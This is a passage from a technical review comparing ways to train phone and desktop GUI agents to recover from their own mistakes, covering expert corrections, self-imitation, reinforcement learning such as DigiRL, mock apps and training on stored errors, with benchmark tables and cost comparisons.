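Training on nearly four times as many recoveries as in the expert's own attempts raised the score by 3.5 points, or about four tasks. Each score averages three test runs that varied by less than two points either way, so the gain is probably more than test noise. A second round of training might still give a different result.

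Better recovery may not explain the gain, either. The expert acts only after the learner has made a mistake, so its steps come mainly from the parts of tasks that are hard for the learner, and training on those parts could also prevent mistakes. Cheng and colleagues report that the trained model was better at noticing, diagnosing and correcting errors in live attempts, but they compared it with the original model, which had been trained on neither the new demonstrations nor the corrections.

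### A closer test on desktop computers

Bu and colleagues, who built the GUI-RobustEval test of recovery, also developed a way to produce recovery examples in bulk. It uses 20,000 desktop tasks, none of them from the tests:

1. An agent attempts each task four times.
2. In the successful attempts, a model looks for a step where the agent would often choose wrongly. The system returns to that step and lets the agent continue, which uncovers new mistakes.
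3. In the failed attempts, a model locates the error and writes advice based on other attempts at the same task. The system returns to the error, and an agent tries to recover with the help of that advice.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds.
5. Other models pick out the correct steps. Fine-tuning uses these as targets and leaves the mistakes in the history.

The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four datasets of 100,000 examples each to find out what the recovery examples contribute. In the table, ordinary success is measured on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and all figures are percentages.

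| Training data | Recognised the error | Success after an error | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| 90% human demonstrations, 10% human corrections | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 90% human demonstrations, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Entirely from agents' attempts, with 10% corrections | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

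The middle two rows are the most informative because they differ in only a tenth of the data. Replacing people's corrections of their own slips with corrections of agents' errors mainly improved recovery, raising success after an error by 8 points and ordinary success by less than 3. Human corrections probably helped so little because people and agents make different mistakes. But the new examples also came from different models and contained different reasoning, so the kind of mistake may not explain the whole gain.

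Bu and colleagues also show that models with similar ordinary success rates can differ in how well they recover from errors. With the same budget of attempts, they compared branching only from successful attempts with branching only from failed ones. The resulting models had ordinary success rates of 19.6% and 19.5%, but after an error, the first succeeded 14.4% of the time and the second 18.1%.

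Ordinary success fell from 21.4% to 14.8% when corrections made up 30% of the training data instead of 10%, which was worse than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues found that even their final model sometimes wasted steps by reconsidering its work too often.

That model, trained on 800,000 examples, did slightly better than OpenCUA-7B from a correct starting point (43.5% against 40.7%) and had a larger lead when it took control five steps after an error (26.7% against 19.0%). These are good results for recovery, but they all come from desktop computers.

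### Copying the model's own successes

A model can also learn without an expert by copying its own successful attempts, as AppVLM did in its practice rounds. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used this method as a baseline for reinforcement learning, so its experiment helps separate the effects of the two.

The experiments started from AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations from Android in the Wild. The tests ran live on emulators and used 96 instructions from each of two parts of that dataset. Some versions trained only on attempts collected in advance, while others also made new attempts during training, with about the same total number of attempts.

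| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Copying successes, collected in advance | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| Copying successes, with continued practice | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, collected in advance | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, with continued practice | 71.9% | 67.2% |

On web shopping, reinforcement learning with continued practice raised success from 17.7% to 67.2%, while copying successes reached 57.8%. Copying successes is still imitation and uses the same −log π loss as before, but the screens and actions come from the model's own live attempts. About 40 of the almost 50 points gained came with that change in data, without replacing imitation with reinforcement learning.

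Those 40 points don't measure recovery, because live practice also showed the model current websites, whereas the human demonstrations were out of date. Bai and colleagues found that training data can become outdated within days. A model trained on attempts from 1 to 3 June gradually got worse when they tested it from 7 to 11 June, while a copy that kept training held its level.

The practice tasks also closely resembled the test tasks. All the web shopping tasks involve five websites and three operations: opening a site, searching it, and selecting a result. A model could improve a great deal by learning how those five sites work.

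A model's own successes may be a poor source of recovery examples. In OpenMobile, the learner's successful attempts contained one recovery per ten attempts, a quarter of the rate in the expert's. Keeping only successes favours attempts in which little went wrong, because a learner that recovers badly rarely succeeds after a mistake. Three rounds of training on its own successes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 25.5% to 33.8%, 11 points less than copying the expert did.

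### Reinforcement learning from task outcomes

When a successful attempt contains a mistake, copying the whole attempt teaches the mistake along with the correction. DigiRL tries to separate them:

1. Run the model on many emulators at once.
2. Have Gemini 1.5 Pro judge from the screen whether each task is complete. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0.
3. Train one small network to estimate the chance of success from the instruction, and another to estimate it from the instruction and the current screen.
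4. Favour successes on tasks where the first network expected failure.
5. Within those attempts, keep the steps that helped, and raise the probability of their actions with the usual imitation loss.
6. Repeat with the updated model.

For any step before the last in a successful attempt, the score that decides whether it helped is

A = w + (1 − w) × (V′ − V)

V and V′ are the estimated chances of success before and after the action. The weight w gives credit for the eventual success and is larger for later steps. Training keeps the step if A is greater than 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps.

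Suppose a web shopping task allows 20 steps, so the threshold is 0.05, and w is 0.1. The model is on a shop's search page, where its estimated chance of success is 0.6. It taps an advertisement by mistake, and the estimate falls to 0.3. The tap scores 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.17, which is below the threshold, so training leaves it out. Pressing "back" returns the estimate to 0.6 and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is above it. Training therefore keeps only the second action, whereas copying the whole attempt would have reinforced both.

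Selecting tasks and steps this way improved results by about 10 points over copying successful attempts alone when the model kept practicing during training. On web shopping tasks, it made no improvement when all the attempts were collected before training, perhaps because the websites had changed since then.

Bai and colleagues also had people sort the remaining failures by type. Failures to recover from a mistake fell most consistently between the cloned model and the reinforcement-learning agent. In one example, the cloned model opened voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of steps, while the reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly found its way back to the search page on a shopping site. But these failures also become less common when a model makes fewer mistakes, so the drop suggests better recovery, but the study didn't measure the recovery rate.

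### Real phones and mock apps

More recently, Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of PhoneBuddy-4B-SFT, each for 50 rounds of updates. One copy trained in real apps and the other in an equal mix of real and mock apps.

The mock apps are working Android programs that Tang and colleagues rebuilt from recordings of real ones. They can return to a fixed starting state, and a program can read their data to check whether a task is complete. Real apps often keep such data on a company's servers, so for these apps Gemini wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a 122-billion-parameter model judged the attempt from what was on the screen. An attempt earned a reward only if it met every criterion.

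People judged the results on real phones, using three kinds of task, with 50 of each. Mini-apps are small programs that run inside the messaging app WeChat.

| Training | AndroidWorld | Real phones, all | One app | Several apps | WeChat mini-apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.3% | 36.7% | 34% | 22% | 54% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning in real apps | 77.2% | 40.7% | 54% | 20% | 48% |
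| SFT, then reinforcement learning in real and mock apps | 83.2% | 45.3% | 62% | 18% | 56% |

The best model beat the SFT model by 23 points on AndroidWorld but by 9 on real phones, where it completed 13 more of the 150 tasks. The net gain came from single-app tasks, of which it completed 14 more. It also completed one more mini-app task, but two fewer tasks that involve several apps.

A difference of two tasks in 50 could easily be chance, so the training may have had no effect on work across apps. It clearly didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48% of the tasks, so they aren't impossible. Tang and colleagues note that their mock tasks mostly stay within one app, so the model got little practice at carrying information from one app to another.

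The study reports only success rates, and its examples of improvement show the final model avoiding the SFT model's mistakes rather than recovering from them. In one, the SFT model searched for hotels without setting the budget limit, while the final model set it. In another, the SFT model pasted old clipboard text into a document because it hadn't copied the new text, while the final model copied the new text first.

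Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve on good imitation data. Cheng and colleagues applied it to an early version of their 8-billion-parameter model, using 244 tasks that the model failed and Gemini completed. The resulting model scored 64.1% on AndroidWorld, compared with 64.7% for the model fine-tuned on the full dataset. It scored two points higher than the fine-tuned model on AndroidLab and one point lower on MobileWorld. They suggest that their practice tasks weren't varied enough and that the training was unstable.

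### Practising on stored errors

A model can be trained on errors without using a live phone during training. For AndroidFlux, Lim and colleagues collected 8,499 decision points from attempts by ten agents. Each consists of a goal, a screen and the history up to that moment. About a quarter come from just after an agent's first error, a quarter from just before it, a quarter from earlier in the same attempts, and the rest from successful attempts.

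They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on samples of these. At each decision point, the model generated eight possible actions, and a reward model, which scores how good an action looks, ranked them. Training made the higher-ranked actions more likely. The generated actions were not run on a phone. Yang and colleagues had also used reinforcement learning on recordings, but they rewarded the model for matching a demonstrator.

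Every version trained on 2,400 decision points. The general data in the table comes from UI-Genie, an existing collection for training reward models. Lim and colleagues tested each version on the same 65 tasks, starting each task once from the beginning and once from just after a recorded error.

| Training data | Solved from the beginning | Solved after the error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13 | 14 |
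| General data only | 15 | 11 |
| After-error data only | 12 | 20 |
| 75% general, 25% after error | 15 | 16 |
| 50% general, 25% after error, 25% before | 19 | 14 |
| 50% general, 35% after error, 15% before | 17 | 17 |
| 40% general, 35% after error, 25% before | 18 | 17 |

This is the most direct test on phones of whether practice on errors improves recovery. Training only on after-error data raised the number of recoveries from 14 to 20, while ordinary successes fell by one task, so fewer first mistakes can't explain the gain in recoveries. Training on general data slightly increased ordinary successes but reduced recoveries. The last two mixtures improved both.

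But the numbers are small, and Lim and colleagues trained each version only once. In an earlier trial, two runs that differed only in their random seed scored two tasks apart when starting from the beginning and four apart when starting after an error. A gain of six recoveries isn't much larger than that.

The test tasks also overlapped with the training tasks. The 8,499 decision points cover 90 of AndroidWorld's 116 task templates, so at least 39 of the 65 test tasks use a template from that collection. The model may have learned to fix mistakes on particular tasks without getting better at recovery in general.

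It is also unclear what the model learned from the rewards. The same kind of reward model did no better than chance at choosing between good and bad actions on AndroidFlux's own test of recovery. Useful guidance may have come from labels showing whether each task was already complete, which training used to withhold the reward when the model tried to stop too early. Repeating the experiment without these labels would show how much they contributed.

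### What each approach costs

The table compares the demands of each approach and the evidence that it improves recovery.

| Change to training | Live attempts | Resets | Check | Evidence on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations (Cheng and colleagues) | Expert attempts each task | Start of task | Expert declares the task finished | Not measured separately |
| Corrections on phones (Cheng and colleagues) | Learner and expert share each attempt | Start of task | A model judges every step | Better than the original model |
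| Corrections on desktops (Bu and colleagues) | 68 per task | Start and chosen later steps | Models judge steps and outcomes | 11.5% to 19.5% when agent corrections replaced human ones |
| Copying successes (Bai and colleagues) | About 1,500 | Start of task | A model judges the outcome | No recovery rate |
| Reinforcement learning (Bai and colleagues) | About 1,500 | Start of task | A model judges the outcome | Fewer failures to recover, no rate |
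| Reinforcement learning (Tang and colleagues) | 50 rounds of practice | Start of task, hard in real apps | A model in real apps, a program in mock apps | Not measured |
| Rewards on stored errors (Lim and colleagues) | None during training | None during training | A reward model scores each action | 14 to 20 of 65 errors |

No study compares all of these on one model and one set of errors. Cheng and colleagues come closest. They compare expert demonstrations, copied successes and corrections on the same base model, but they measure ordinary success.

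Live attempts take time even on emulators. Bai and colleagues reached 1.74 attempts a minute with 64 processors, so 1,000 attempts would take nearly ten hours. The method of Bu and colleagues needs at least 1.36 million attempts for its 20,000 tasks, and many of those attempts have to return to an exact point partway through a task. Training on stored errors avoids these live attempts, but someone first has to run the agents that make the errors and then find where each attempt went wrong.

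Checks can be wrong too, which does lasting damage in training because the model learns to repeat whatever passed. Bai and colleagues' automatic judge gave success rates within about 3 percentage points of those given by human judges for almost all the models they tested. Bu and colleagues' judges agreed with people about 90% of the time. A program that reads a mock app's data is more dependable, as long as its rules describe the task correctly.

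Resetting an app is hardest for tasks where mistakes matter most. Bai and colleagues left out tasks that involved Amazon or adding items to a basket, which often triggered checks for automated users. They also left out tasks that needed a Google account. Ending a training run doesn't reverse a payment or unsend a message in a real app. A mock app can be reset, so an agent could practise what to do after paying the wrong person without anyone losing money.
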